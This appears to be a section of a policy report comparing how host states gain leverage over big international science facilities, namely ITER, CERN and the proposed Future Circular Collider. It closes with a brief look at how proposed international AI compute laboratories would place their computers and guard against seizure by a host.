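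French companies are strongest in the routine running of the site. Belpomo, who manages construction of ITER's buildings, names ADF, Dalkia, Assystem, Dietsmann, SPIE and REEL, most of them French, as the companies that already look after the site's industrial systems. Their contracts cover electrical networks, cooling, ventilation, control systems and lifting equipment, and some include operating the equipment as well as repairing it. The French group DAHER has handled ITER's logistics since 2012. If France wanted to keep the site working without the organization's consent, these companies would be more useful to it than the builders, whose work is nearly finished.

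### What members can still withhold

The other members' main protection is that the reactor cannot work without the essential parts they supply, as the long repairs to the faulty sectors showed. A vessel with only eight of its nine sectors cannot hold a vacuum, and neither France nor F4E can force a Korean or Japanese factory to finish an order.

A government that wanted to withhold a part might not have to break the agreement. Under Article 20, nothing in the agreement requires members to transfer equipment or technology "contrary to national export control or related laws and regulations". Each member writes its own export laws, so the exception could be broad. The other members could object that a new restriction was only a pretext, but they could not force the dispute into court.

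This leverage declines as the parts arrive. Korea had a strong position while its sectors were in Ulsan, but it cannot take them back once they are in the pit. The members will still have some influence during operation, because ITER wants the original manufacturers to maintain its most specialized equipment. Belpomo's examples are the superconducting magnets, the cooling plant's compressors, the measuring instruments and the gyrotrons, which heat the gas with microwaves. A French maintenance company could probably keep the pumps running for years, but it might not be able to replace a failed gyrotron without help from the country that built it.

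### Russia after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine also tested this arrangement, because several members might have preferred to do without Russia but needed its parts. Russian work was already built into the machine, including superconducting strands for ITER's magnets made at a factory in Glazov.

Russia continued to deliver parts after it invaded Ukraine. PF1, a large ring-shaped magnet built in St Petersburg, reached the site in February 2023, and ITER has since built a facility where it can test the magnet at its operating temperature before installing it. In its report on 2024, the ITER Organization (2025) put Russia's total credit for in-kind contributions at 132,995 units, or 7.4% of the total for all members, compared with 110,427 for the United States. About 2,800 of Russia's units appear to have been credited in 2024, which would mean ITER was still accepting Russian work almost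 three years into the war.

These totals cover everything since construction began, so they do not show whether Russia's deliveries slowed after 2022. They also do not measure how much losing a particular part would disrupt ITER. Losing a cheap component with only one supplier could cause more trouble than losing an expensive one with several.

Unlike ITER, CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes. Russia had never been a CERN member, and the LHC was already running. ITER still needed major Russian components and kept working with Russia, which supports the dependence view. But Russia was also a full member of ITER, and the other members had no power to end its membership, so a break would have been harder there even without that dependence.

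Russia could have left ITER. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which a member gives notice, so notice given in December 2026 would take effect at the end of 2027. A member that withdraws must still pay its construction debt and, if the reactor has started operating, its share of the cost of dismantling it. These rules deter a member from leaving to save money, but they are less effective against one that is prepared to ignore its debts, because the remaining members could not force its factories to deliver.

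### Who learns to build a reactor

France might still gain an advantage over the other members if assembling the reactor teaches its engineers how all the parts work together. The ITER Agreement tries to prevent any member from keeping such knowledge to itself. If a company develops a new welding method under an ITER contract, for example, its government must ensure that the other members receive a free and irrevocable licence to use it in public fusion research. For commercial fusion, they are entitled to a licence on terms at least as good as anyone else gets. These rights continue after a member withdraws.

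The rules are weaker for trade secrets that a company already had. The ITER Organization gets a free licence to use them for building, running and repairing the reactor, but has to keep them confidential. Other members, including Euratom, can ask to buy a licence or the finished item, but the supplier's government only has to use its "best efforts" to arrange this. So France does not acquire a Korean manufacturer's trade secrets just by hosting the part it made.

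*The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a common database in which agencies and contractors declare their inventions so that others can ask for licences. What a welder learns from practice is much harder to record. In a survey for the F4E study, 77% of suppliers said their technical know-how had improved, though only 61 replied. The study also found that contracts for buildings involved less innovation than those for reactor components. French companies won most of their money from building contracts, where they probably had the least to learn about fusion.

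China may be gaining as much from the assembly as France. Its engineers lead the consortium that builds the modules, and two of its fusion institutes belong to the consortium, so they can apply the experience to their own machines at home. France's Framatome is learning alongside them. The people who know most about how the whole reactor fits together work for the ITER Organization, which recruits from all ITER members and gives contracts of up to five years at a time. Since 2023 the organization has also shared its knowledge with private fusion companies, and Belpomo reports that it has given them more than 500 documents.

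France has one advantage that does not depend on contracts. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, has its own tokamak next to ITER at Cadarache. After successful experiments there in early 2025, the CEA's head of fundamental research said the results put French scientists in the front rank for preparing ITER's operation, as Bailleux (2025) reported in *Cadarache : une nouvelle étape est franchie dans la fusion nucléaire*. The CEA has an interest in saying so, but a team with a working machine a few minutes away can plausibly exchange people and ideas with ITER more easily than most.

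Even so, hosting ITER has not given France a secure lead in fusion. Becoulet (2026), an ITER scientist writing in a personal capacity, argues that ITER has taken up most of France's attention while new projects and private companies have appeared elsewhere, so the country urgently needs to decide what role it wants in the field.

The clearest case of knowledge that only the host will gain is France's dismantling of the reactor at the end of the project. Euratom must give the other members all relevant information from that work, but the agreement's rules on sharing intellectual property do not cover what France develops while doing it. French companies could therefore own the methods for dismantling a large fusion reactor and sell them to countries that have one.

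## What states pay to host, and the contest for the ITER site

French companies have won most of the work on the ITER site, but Europe gave up a lot to have the reactor there. Before the members signed the ITER Agreement, Europe and Japan competed for a year and a half to host the project. Japan agreed to let Europe host it in return for jobs, orders and a research programme on its own territory.

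### Cadarache against Rokkasho

Canada's offer started the competition, gave the project credibility and sped up the other bids, according to the ITER Organization's *28 June 2005*. Experts at Cadarache updated their mid-1990s study of the site, and France proposed it to its European partners. Spain proposed Vandellòs, the site of an existing nuclear power station on the coast south of Tarragona.

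Europe put forward Cadarache as the ITER site, and Spain got the European domestic agency, probably as consolation. The European Union (2005) confirmed in a statement to the other parties that Spain would host the agency. Spain provides the agency's offices in Barcelona free of charge, a benefit that Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) value at €3.2 million for the year.

Japan's candidate was Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. India had not yet joined, so there were six parties. Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) reported that China and Russia supported Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho. Counting the two bidders, the parties were split three to three, and they were looking for a consensus.

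Negotiators tried to break the deadlock by planning a set of fusion research projects, called the Broader Approach, for whichever party did not get the reactor. The ITER Organization describes the projects as scientific and economic "compensation". Workshops in January 2004 produced a list of possible projects, but meetings in Vienna that February and June did not settle the site. Japan sent Europe a written proposal on the roles of host and non-host in September, and Europe replied in November with its idea of a "privileged partnership".

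The two sides agreed terms on 5 May 2005. On 28 June, ministers meeting in Moscow named Cadarache as the site in the ITER parties' *Joint Declaration*. Yasuo Shimomura, who led the international ITER team, told Physics Today that Japan conceded because it wanted ITER to succeed and further delay would have harmed the project.

### The terms of the settlement

The ITER parties' *Joint Paper* (2005) sets out terms for a "Host" and a "non-Host" without saying which party is which. The host would pay 50% of the construction cost and also pay to prepare the site, while the non-host and each of the other parties would pay 10% of the construction cost. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device* (2005) gives the estimated construction cost at the time as €4.6 billion, which makes the shares about €2.3 billion for the host and €460 million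 for the non-host.

The host also had to use part of its contribution to buy components from the non-host's industry. These purchases would equal 10% of ITER's components, so Japan could supply 20% of the components while paying for 10%. The host and non-host would each put another €339 million (¥49 billion) into joint research on the non-host's territory.

Other terms limited the host's influence over the project. The host would give the non-host a fifth of its staff posts, leaving the host with 40% of the total and the non-host with 20%. It would support a suitably qualified candidate from the non-host for Director-General and accept a voting system that prevented it from dominating the ITER Council. A significant number of Council meetings would take place in the non-host's territory. If the parties later built a demonstration power reactor together, the host would support the non-host's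 bid to host it.

Europe and Japan had therefore agreed how to divide the host's advantage before they named the host. This resembles sharing a cake by having one child cut and the other choose. If neither side knew in May which role it would get, both had reason to make the non-host's share acceptable. But the comparison may not fit, because the negotiators could have guessed the result by then. The day before the Moscow meeting, *Fusion site expected to go to France* reported that France would probably get the site, and Japan a large share of the orders and the post of project head.

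The settlement gave Japan no share in the powers that a host has outside the organization, such as French nuclear licensing and control over the site's electricity supply and the policing of its staff. The negotiators may have considered these powers unimportant or seen no way to share them. On the control view, Europe kept the powers that would matter most in a crisis, even though it gave away votes and posts.

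### How far Europe kept its promises

Europe kept its promise about the Director-General, since ITER's first two were both Japanese.

Euratom has also paid for the extra Japanese components, though slowly. Fusion for Energy (F4E) transfers the money to Japan's agency in annual cash payments. The original bargain relied on cost estimates from ITER's final design report that soon proved too low. This may be why Japan asked for more. In January 2014 Euratom agreed to add €75 million. According to F4E, it paid €70 million of this in 2020 and smaller sums in 2021 and 2025. Adjusted for inflation, it still owed about €3.8 million at the end of 2025.

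Japan's share of ITER staff has remained well below the promised 20%. In July 2026 Europe had 55.6% of staff and associates, and no other member had more than 14.2%, according to Agence ITER France. The posts that India took up when it joined do not fully explain Japan's shortfall. The shortfall is not clear evidence of bad faith, because Europe could not make Japanese engineers apply.

Japan did get its research programme. Government of Japan and Euratom's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community* covers three projects:

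- engineering work for a facility that would test materials under the neutron bombardment they would face in a fusion reactor;
- a fusion research centre;
- a smaller "satellite" tokamak to support ITER.

All three are in Japan, as the European Commission (2006) explained when it proposed the agreement. Europe and Japan appoint equal numbers to the steering committee, which decides by consensus, but Japan has the advantages of a host. Its agency houses the project teams and obtains the permits. It also owns European components once it and the project leader have accepted them at the site. France does not gain ownership of the parts that other members deliver to ITER, so in this respect Japan has more control over the smaller machine than France has over ITER.

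The two sides extended the programme in March 2020. F4E had spent €96 million on the first phase, in 2025 prices, and expects the second to cost it €576 million. It had paid €82 million of that by the end of 2025. F4E planned to commit €56.3 million to the programme in 2025 but committed only €22.6 million, partly because contracts for new parts for the satellite tokamak were delayed. These figures cover only F4E's own spending, so they do not show whether Europe as a whole provided the full €339 million.

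Nothing has yet tested the promise to support Japan as host of a demonstration reactor, which applies only if countries build one together.

### What France and its regions pay for ITER

France pays 20% of Europe's share of ITER's construction costs, in addition to what it contributes through the EU budget. Since Europe's share is five-elevenths, this comes to one-eleventh of the total, as much as China or the United States pays. France does not have its own seat on the ITER Council, as those two countries do.

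The cost has risen a great deal since France won the site. In January 2013 the government told a member of parliament that France would pay about €1.1 billion in 2008 prices, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 2561*. F4E now puts Europe's construction costs at €16 billion in the same prices, and a fifth of that is €3.2 billion. France will pay less, because the formula leaves out administration, transport and some other items, but its bill has probably more than doubled.

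France has sometimes paid late. In 2024 it cut that year's payment from €126.6 million to €60 million. It made up €5 million of the shortfall in 2025, on top of its regular contribution, and F4E's 2026 budget included another €20.5 million. That would leave about €41 million for France to pay by the end of 2027. An exchange of letters in 2022 commits France to the 20% for the life of the project, but France, the Commission and F4E discuss the timing of payments every year, so France evidently has some room to put its own budget first.

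Local governments offered money before Europe had chosen its candidate site. In 2001 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, six départements and the Aix area pledged €467 million, including €152 million from the region, according to the ITER Organization's *Provence Region pledges an extra EUR 43 million to ITER*. The region later promised another €43 million. *Financial agreement in support of ITER signed by French regional authorities* (Griffith, 2006) gives a total of €735 million, including contributions from the French state and the CEA.

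These sums overlap with France's 20%, so adding the €735 million to it would count some money twice. The package Griffith describes covers the experiment itself as well as land, schooling and transport, and the government's 2013 answer lists local authorities among the sources of France's construction money.

Hosting ITER also required spending on land and transport. France provided 180 hectares, cleared and levelled the site, and connected it to water and electricity, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER in France*. Heavy components travel about 100 km by road from the coast. To make room for them, builders put up a retaining wall beside the river Durance, widened the road through the Mirabeau pass and replaced a canal bridge at Jouques. Local drivers also use the improved road.

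The region paid for the permanent buildings of the international school at Manosque, which had 907 pupils in 2023–24. About a third were not from ITER families, so part of the spending benefits other residents.

The last cost will come when France dismantles the reactor. The members' fund for this work is based on an estimate of €530 million in 2001 prices. ITER made that estimate for an earlier version of the project and intends to review it. If the work costs more than the fund holds, France may have to pay the difference.

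### Extra money for CERN

Switzerland has also given CERN more than its ordinary contribution. CHIPP's *CERN* (2008), a fact sheet from the Swiss Institute for Particle Physics, lists special contributions of 126.4 million francs over about 20 years. That averages 6.3 million a year, about a fifth of the roughly 30 million that Switzerland was then paying annually as a member.

The largest item was 33.8 million for an LHC tunnel and ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors. The canton of Geneva paid nearly half of this. Another 27.6 million supported the European strategy for particle physics. Switzerland also counts 27 million in interest on contributions it paid early to help CERN through cash shortages, and 4 million for a pumping station.

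Some of the money stayed in Switzerland. The list includes 13.2 million for a test beam at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss national laboratory. After Geneva's donation, CERN put 8.8 million into the Swiss groups' work on ATLAS.

The total excludes interest-free construction loans of just under 46 million francs. It also excludes a large wooden exhibition hall, the Palais de l'Equilibre, which Switzerland gave CERN for its fiftieth anniversary. The Swiss army moved the hall to Geneva and reassembled it.

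No comparable list of French payments to CERN appears to be public. France's best-documented extra contribution is land, some of which it leases to CERN for a symbolic rent.

### Costs and gains side by side

The table leaves out ordinary membership contributions to CERN, which in 2026 are 159.7 million francs for France and 46.5 million for Switzerland, according to CERN's *2026 annual contributions*.

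| Host | Main costs | Main gains |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, at ITER | About 45% of construction; extra orders and posts for Japan; €339 million promised for research in Japan | The site; 55.6% of staff and associates; a veto over Council decisions on safety and licensing |
| France, at ITER | A fifth of Europe's construction share (€134 million in 2025); 180 hectares; roads and a school; dismantling | About 60% of F4E's payments to contractors, or €1.9 billion in 2018–2024; local jobs; the power to license |
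| Switzerland, at CERN | 126.4 million francs in special contributions up to 2008; 46 million in interest-free loans; land | About a quarter of contracts; 8% of staff |
| France, at CERN | Land, some at a symbolic rent | About 29% of contracts, including electricity; 35% of staff |

These columns cannot be summed into a profit or loss, partly because CERN repays loans but keeps gifts. CHIPP calculates that Swiss companies won 213 million francs more in contracts between 2003 and 2007 than Switzerland paid in contributions. That difference is well above two decades of special contributions, but the Swiss treasury did not receive the money.

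Forecasts made during a bid are even less reliable. In June 2005, *Fusion site expected to go to France* (2005) reported a forecast of up to 10,000 jobs. By July 2026, ITER had issued 5,794 access badges, including contractors' badges. The forecast may have included jobs away from the site, but nobody has shown that all 10,000 were created.

### Why states still compete

The hosts mostly say they want to stay at the centre of a field. CHIPP presents Switzerland's special contributions as proof of the political will to keep CERN in the country and to train young scientists there. President Emmanuel Macron said on a visit to the laboratory that France was determined "to maintain our leading position in this field", according to Swissinfo's *Macron visits CERN to reiterate French ambitions*. Jobs and business were also an attraction for Provence.

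Hosts may also be paying for a better chance at the next machine, because the staff, suppliers and infrastructure a state acquires with one facility make its next bid cheaper. CERN put the LHC in the tunnel it had already dug for LEP because a new one would have cost too much, and no rival site could offer that saving. Becoulet has suggested that France consider hosting a European neutron source for fusion research, partly because it would fit well with ITER at Cadarache.

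This fits the dependence view fairly well. Europe needed Japan's agreement and paid for it, while Japan wanted the reactor enough to accept it on another continent. But Japan's bargaining power came largely from having a site to offer. Once ITER's members had poured the foundations at Cadarache, they could no longer threaten to build the reactor at Rokkasho. Partners who want concessions from a host have the most bargaining power before they choose the site.

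It is harder to rule out that governments bid to host a facility because they want power over it, since they would be unlikely to say so in public. But Europe gave up influence inside the project, including the top post, to get the site. Control would also have brought France little, because ITER's members share its results. Income, prestige and an advantage in the next competition are enough to explain the bids.

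## Local consent to the Future Circular Collider

The Future Circular Collider (FCC) would take CERN into places where it has never had a site. Its ring would run under the French departments of Ain and Haute-Savoie and the canton of Geneva. France and Switzerland consulted residents in 2026, but neither consultation was a vote. The CERN Council will decide in 2028 at the earliest whether to go ahead.

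### The proposed ring

*Projet du futur collisionneur circulaire* (2026), a dossier for the public by CERN and the French grid operator RTE, describes a 90.7 km tunnel that would pass under Lake Geneva. Shafts up to 400 metres deep would connect it to eight surface sites, seven of them in France. Two would be in Ain (Ferney-Voltaire and Challex) and five in Haute-Savoie (Nangy, Éteaux, Charvonnex, Cercier and Vulbens). The only Swiss site would be at Presinge, near Geneva. All four experiments would be under French sites.

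The first machine in the tunnel would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, from the late 2040s. A more powerful proton collider might replace it in the 2070s.

| | Estimate for the first machine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 15 billion francs (€16 billion) | CERN's 2025 budget was 1.22 billion francs |
| Excavated rock | 14.7 million tonnes over about five years | About 8,000 tonnes a day |
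| Electricity | 1.1–1.7 terawatt-hours a year | The LHC uses about 0.7 |
| Water | 1.9 million cubic metres a year | About the same as the LHC |

The figures for investment and rock also appear in CNDP's *Projet d'accélérateur de particules* (2026), the press kit of the commission that ran the French debate. The investment figure excludes staff and running costs. With those costs and eventual dismantling included, the dossier's estimates add up to about 38 billion francs between 2024 and 2064.

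CERN has not settled how to pay for the collider. Private donors had pledged €860 million by December 2025, about 5% of the investment, but CERN would have to change its statutes to accept the money. CERN also hopes for a contribution from the EU's next long-term budget.

The FCC would prolong CERN's dependence on French electricity. The collider would need three new connections to the high-voltage grid, all in France, with a combined capacity of 220 megawatts.

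### Why the ring would be near Geneva

CERN wants to build the collider next to its existing site because it could reuse equipment and infrastructure there. Particles would start in a new injector on the Prévessin campus. Building an entire accelerator complex elsewhere would cost more and use more resources.

Geology further limits the choice of route. CERN wants to dig mainly in molasse, a fairly soft rock, and to avoid fractured limestone and water under high pressure. Its engineers compared about a hundred routes and found that a ring of about 91 km suited the region best. They rejected a route west of the Jura mountains because nearly 60 km of tunnel would have crossed poor ground, adding more than 30% to the cost. A route closer to Lake Geneva would have needed shafts more than 500 metres deep and had room for only two experiments.

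Europe and Japan offered competing sites for ITER. The FCC has no rival site in Europe, so CERN cannot threaten to build it where the neighbours are more welcoming. CERN could, however, choose a different machine. The dossier reproduces a March 2026 comparison of the options by the group that advises on European strategy for particle physics. The group scored each machine out of 30, where 30 is what the FCC's electron and proton colliders would achieve together.

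| Machine | Construction cost, billion francs | Precision measurements | Search for new physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, first machine | 15.3 | 22 | 23 |
| FCC with two experiments instead of four | 12.9 | 15 | 17 |
| LCF 250, a linear collider | 9.4 | 10 | 16 |
| CLIC 380, a linear collider | 7.5 | 10 | 16 |
| LEP3, a new machine in the LHC tunnel | 4.1 | 15 | 17 |

If the neighbours blocked the FCC, CERN would still have LEP3 as an option. LEP3 would use an existing tunnel, and it matches the scores of the smaller FCC for less than a third of the price. But it would consume about as much electricity as the FCC, and its engineers have yet to prove that it would work in such a small ring. It also could not lead to a machine with much higher energy, and that prospect is a large part of the FCC's appeal to physicists.

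China has designed a similar ring of about 100 km but left it out of its 2026–2030 plan. According to CERN and RTE, Chinese scientists could propose it again in 2030 if Europe does not build the FCC. Japan has considered hosting a linear collider, but its government has given no encouraging sign.

### Four months of debate in France

French law requires a public debate on projects as expensive as the FCC. CERN and RTE applied together in October 2025 to the national public debate commission, an independent authority that takes no position on the projects it examines. The debate ran from 2 June to 1 October 2026. It covered whether to build the collider at all, unlike the public enquiry on ITER, which came after members had chosen the site and signed a treaty.

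The commission held public meetings, online sessions and school workshops, and set up a group of 25 to 30 people aged 18 to 25. More than 2,400 people took part, according to *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN* (Terra, 2026). They chose to participate, so their opinions may not be typical of the cross-border area, which has just over a million inhabitants.

The commission was due to publish its conclusions on 3 December. No account of them seems to have appeared by 5 December, so it is unclear whether it met that date. Once it publishes its conclusions, CERN and RTE have three months to answer its questions and recommendations and to announce whether they will continue their studies. The commission then gives an opinion on how complete the answers are. CERN does not have to accept the recommendations.

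Even so, CNDP reports that developers changed or abandoned their projects after more than 60% of its debates. That figure combines small adjustments with cancellations, so it gives little idea of how likely the FCC is to be stopped.

If the Council approves the FCC, CERN will apply for permits in France and Switzerland. CERN and RTE acknowledge that even after a Council vote, digging could not start until both countries authorized it. An environmental assessment is due to start in 2027, and construction could begin in about 2032.

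The French state can also help the project overcome local resistance. It can issue a declaration of public utility for the power lines and substations, which is a formal finding that a project is in the general interest. The declaration makes it possible to compel owners who refuse to sell land for a substation or allow a line across their fields. The energy minister signs it for lines at 400,000 volts, and the prefect for substations and lines at 225,000 volts. France used a similar decree to acquire land for CERN in the 1980s.

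### Federal planning and the Geneva initiative

Geneva's voters have no referendum on the FCC like the one they had on CERN in June 1953, when they approved the laboratory by 16,539 votes to 7,332, a majority of 69%.

The Swiss consultation ran from 18 May to 2 October 2026. A consortium hired by CERN organized it, and two independent experts, Dominique Bourg and Chantal Balet, supervised it. The consultation followed established Swiss practice, while the French debate followed a procedure set out in law.

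The Swiss federal government now has the main planning powers over the FCC. La Télé's *Initiative au CERN pour donner la parole aux Genevois sur le FCC* (2026) reports that this puts the project on the same footing as airport planning and military infrastructure. The canton can still give a formal opinion where federal law provides for one. Raphaël Mahaim, a Green member of the national parliament from the neighbouring canton of Vaud, argues that cantonal building law would have worked perfectly well. Christina Meissner, a member of Geneva's parliament for the Centre party, blames the cantonal government for giving all its power to the federal government. But the Geneva chamber of commerce backed planning rules for CERN.

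On 6 October 2026 a coalition of local and environmental groups launched an initiative to amend Geneva's constitution. The coalition includes the Geneva branch of WWF, a heritage society and a residents' association from Presinge. Under the proposal, Geneva's citizens would vote to decide any opinion the canton gives on a CERN construction project that needs a permit. The vote would bind the canton but not the federal government, which could still approve the project.

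The coalition needs 5,696 signatures and plans to submit them in mid-February 2027. It admits there is little time to hold a vote before the CERN Council's decision, which La Télé says is due in May 2028. Mahaim cannot imagine the federal government or CERN's other members ignoring a no vote. This may be optimistic, but a Swiss minister would certainly find it awkward to support the FCC soon after Geneva had voted against it.

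### Conditions, objections and the case for building

The French communes near Geneva have neither accepted nor rejected the collider. Their joint body, the Pôle métropolitain du Genevois français, represents 117 communes with about 431,000 inhabitants. In late September it asked for protection of natural resources, controls on any influx of people and a seat in the project's governance, according to WRS's *New CERN collider still under consideration*. The request for controls reflects the area's rapid growth, already about 6,000 inhabitants a year.

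The request for a seat points to a difference in how the two countries represent local government. Since 2021 a committee of CERN, France and Switzerland has examined where and how to build the FCC. Geneva's cantonal government sits on it alongside the Swiss federal authorities. The only French members are the regional prefecture and France's diplomatic mission in Geneva, which both represent the national government. The French communes where seven of the eight surface sites would be built have no representative of their own.

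The Pôle does not represent every commune concerned, since the Annecy area, at the southern end of the ring, does not belong to it. WRS reports that the communes will not "sign off" without guarantees, but the procedures that CERN and RTE describe do not require their sign-off.

In September, 80 local elected officials from both countries also published a joint appeal for more transparency. *Haute Savoie : 80 élus exigent plus de transparence sur le méga-collisionneur* (Terra, 2026) reports that they thought the consultation too short for such a large project and CERN's communication incomplete and poorly suited to the public, though they did not dispute the project's scientific value. CERN replied that it had not yet carried out the environmental impact studies and that the consultation was meant to refine the project, not to approve it. This is a fair answer about the procedure, but it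 means that residents had to give their views before anyone could tell them what the effects would be.

The officials also feared years of lorry traffic near nature reserves. Terra reports their estimate of hundreds of millions of tonnes of rubble, which is many times CERN's figure and almost certainly wrong. Their concern about traffic is more realistic. If all 14.7 million tonnes left by road in 25-tonne loads, there would be about 320 loads a day for five years, spread over several sites. CERN has not yet decided how it will move, reuse or store the rock.

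The Geneva coalition raises similar concerns about lorries, farmland, cooling water and greenhouse gases, and assumes that the collider will cost twice the official estimate. Mahaim says the campaign is fighting excess, not science.

One member of the coalition, the environmental association noe21, objects mainly to how the decision will be made. It argues that residents may ask questions but have no right to refuse, because only the CERN Council decides and governments appoint its delegates. It also says that most of the public who spoke seemed hostile, and that the organizers did not try to measure support. In its *Lecture commentée du Premier support d'information du CERN* (2026), noe21 complained that CERN had not released the full dossier two weeks before the consultation began, as it should have. Without the dossier, opponents could not check CERN's figures on costs and consumption.

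Supporters argue that the FCC would keep Europe at the centre of particle physics after the LHC closes in about 2041. It would measure the Higgs boson and other particles with unprecedented precision and might reveal undiscovered physics, according to *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026), an article from France's national institute for nuclear and particle physics, whose scientists took part in the debate. CERN and RTE warn that without a new collider, CERN would gradually lose researchers, jobs and its reason for existing. They also point out that CERN shares its data freely, while another country that built such a machine might not.

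The economic case is weaker. CERN expects the project to support about 13,000 jobs in France and Switzerland, and to bring the two countries 520 million francs of spending a year once it is running. But the dossier does not divide the jobs between the two countries, let alone between communes (Galand, 2026, *Projet FCC : 16 milliards pour le futur collisionneur du CERN*). Residents of a village next to a shaft cannot tell from these figures whether their village would gain anything.

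In its cost-benefit analysis, CERN estimates benefits of about 24 billion francs and costs of about 20 billion in present value, a ratio of 1.2. Construction makes up about 10 billion of the costs, so a 40% overrun there would eliminate the surplus. The analysis leaves out some less certain benefits worth about 6.4 billion, which might absorb a larger overrun.

Local harm has hardly any effect on this ratio. For example, the analysis values the natural benefits of farmland at €574 per hectare a year, or about €44,000 a year for all 76 hectares it assumes CERN would reserve. Most of the project's benefits come from scientific training, suppliers' profits, free software and research, and many of the recipients would live far from the ring. A project can therefore be worthwhile for Europe as a whole but leave Presinge or Cercier worse off.

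### Who can refuse, delay or advise

| Body | What it can do about the FCC |
|---|---|
| French communes | Advise; they might delay the project by going to court |
| French public debate commission | Advise; CERN must reply to its recommendations |
| French government and its prefects | Refuse or delay permits; overrule landowners who object to power lines |
| Geneva's voters | Nothing binding at present; if the initiative succeeds, decide the canton's advice |
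| Canton of Geneva | Advise, where federal law provides for it |
| Swiss federal government | Refuse or delay permits |
| CERN Council | Refuse the project, or approve it subject to French and Swiss permits |

The two national governments have little power to block the FCC in the Council, where they have two votes and approval needs 17 of 25. The Finance Committee must also recommend major projects, by both a majority of delegations and a majority weighted by contributions. The hosts pay only about a sixth of those contributions.

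The host states have much more power over construction on their own territory. A ring with a gap in it is useless, so either host could stop the whole machine by refusing permits for its own part. Switzerland would have only one of the eight surface sites, but its refusal would be as effective as France's. This strongly supports the control view, because no majority of the other members could build the tunnel without the hosts' permission. But the power to block a new machine would not help a host take over or run the machines CERN already has.

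These powers belong to national officials, but most of the disruption would fall on communes. In France, the host state includes a president who wants to keep the country at the front of particle physics, a prefect who has to find a route for a power line, and a mayor worried about lorries. In Switzerland, the federal and cantonal governments can take different positions, and voters may disagree with both. CERN's other member states cannot assume that a promise from the French or Swiss government settles the matter, even though both governments can legally override most opposition.

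### Local opposition and bargaining in the Council

Local opposition can help a government negotiate. France could tell the other members that Haute-Savoie will not accept the FCC unless CERN pays for rail transport of the excavated rock or guarantees local jobs. If the other members believe this, they might agree, because they cannot move the ring to another region.

The argument works only if the government is constrained. Switzerland has made it less convincing by moving the planning decision to the federal government. If that government can approve the FCC against Geneva's advice, its partners can ask it to do so. The change makes Switzerland a more reliable host but weakens its excuse for demanding concessions. A clear refusal by Geneva's voters would restore some of that excuse, because federal ministers would lose support by overriding it, even if they could do so legally.

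Local opposition could also weaken the hosts' position. They are asking other countries to pay for most of a machine that would bring jobs and contracts mainly to the Geneva region. Several members have already made their support depend on getting more of CERN's posts. If these members also expect lawsuits and delays, they may prefer LEP3 or keep their money. This seems the greater risk for France, whose president has publicly backed CERN's ambitions. A local refusal would give a government with doubts about the cost a convenient reason to withdraw.

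The dependence view therefore explains the bargaining better than the control view does. Either host can block the FCC, but a host that wants the machine gains little from that power because it still needs others' money to build it. Like ITER's members before the site was chosen, the communes can ask for the most before the decision, when a dispute might still deprive CERN of the support it needs.

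## What a host could do with frontier AI compute on its soil

No group of governments has yet built an international laboratory for frontier AI, so there is no record of how a host would treat one. But researchers have published several plans for one, and some are detailed enough to show how much of it one state would hold.

### Where the proposals would put the computers

The fullest European plan is *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, which the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations produced in 2024. It proposes a laboratory with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on one to five campuses. Most of the researchers would work in a separate hub, in a well-connected city where scientists would want to live. The laboratory would cost €31.5 billion in total over three years, including €13 billion for the superchips. The plan's criteria for a computing campus are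 space, steady low-carbon electricity, fast internet connections and good transport. They do not include the host's laws or its reliability in a dispute.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into an institutional design. It proposes putting sensitive research in one central facility and spreading other work across partner institutions and several computing sites, so that more countries benefit. A host might pay more than other members, for example by financing its own infrastructure. This would help the budget, but a state that paid for the buildings and power lines would probably own them too, which would give it more control over the chips inside.

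Member states would control the laboratory through a board, which could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology, or expel it after a serious breach. ITER's members cannot expel one another. But Petropoulos and colleagues do not explain what would happen to a computing campus if the board expelled its host state.

Petropoulos and colleagues also advise against founding the laboratory by treaty, the way governments founded CERN, because this would take too long. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research with industry. EuroHPC, which buys and runs European supercomputers, is one, and it was operating ten months after it was proposed. They do not discuss immunity from jurisdiction, inviolability, or the host's powers over electricity, permits and police.

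*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the more drastic step of giving one highly secure laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI. The states that signed up would ban large training runs everywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral location and suggest Singapore for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. They cite CERN and ITER as examples of organizations that keep control of a technology by concentrating it in one place.

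The ban would put the host in an unusually strong position if the treaty collapsed, because the world's only working frontier laboratory would be on its soil until other countries restarted theirs. The laboratory would also need the host's help to keep its secrets. Scientists would sign secrecy agreements and could go to prison for breaking them. An international organization has no prisons, so some state's police and courts, presumably the host's, would have to enforce the agreements.

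Of these plans, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, takes the danger of seizure by a host most seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan would put half the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in allied countries. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, whereas CERN's hosts have one vote each.

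Forethought proposes giving every founding member access to kill switches and a part of the encrypted model weights, to stop the United States from taking "full control of the data centres after creating AGI". But the draft treaty in the same paper includes neither measure and has no article on who may enter the sites.

Forethought took its model from Intelsat, the organization that Western countries and Japan set up in 1964 to run a shared satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and an American company managed the system for its first 15 years. The other members later won a 40% cap on the American vote. But the host of an AI project could shut the other members out by denying them access to the site, which no host could do with Intelsat because its satellites were in orbit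 and its members could own their ground stations.

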